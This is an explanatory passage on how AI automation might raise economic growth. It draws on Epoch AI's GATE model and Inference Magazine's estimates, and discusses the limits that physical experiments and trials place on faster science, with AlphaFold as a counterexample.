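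In GATE, a growth model from Epoch AI, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises with the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. The amount of AI labour depends on the computing power available for inference, and the computing power needed can vary substantially between tasks. Investment in chips therefore drives growth both by adding AI workers and by widening the range of tasks they can do. A fixed chip stock would remove the first source of growth and weaken the second.

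### Large gains and transformative ones

An 11% gain spread over ten years would add about one percentage point a year to growth. That is large compared with the gain from steam engines, which Inference Magazine reports added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years and 0.38% for another 20. But growth would return to its old rate once the economy reached the ceiling. With 34% coverage and unlimited copies, AI would add almost nine percentage points a year to growth for a decade. That could reasonably count as transformative while it lasted, but it would require AI that can do all remote work.

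Inference Magazine calls its estimate of 3% to 9% "transformative, but not explosive". The industrial revolution raised growth for much longer than a decade because invention continued. Copies of today's AI could have a similar effect only if they kept speeding up invention in other fields, but most sciences need physical experiments. The US has about 146,000 medical scientists, and Inference Magazine estimates that running ten times as many experiments, with ideas no better than today's, could take about 1.4 million people and new buildings for them to work in. Trials and approval also take time. The malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials.

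AI can sometimes make experiments unnecessary. Finding a protein's structure required slow laboratory work until Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the results of earlier experiments to predict structures. But AlphaFold was a new, specialized system, and running more copies of an older model would not have produced it.
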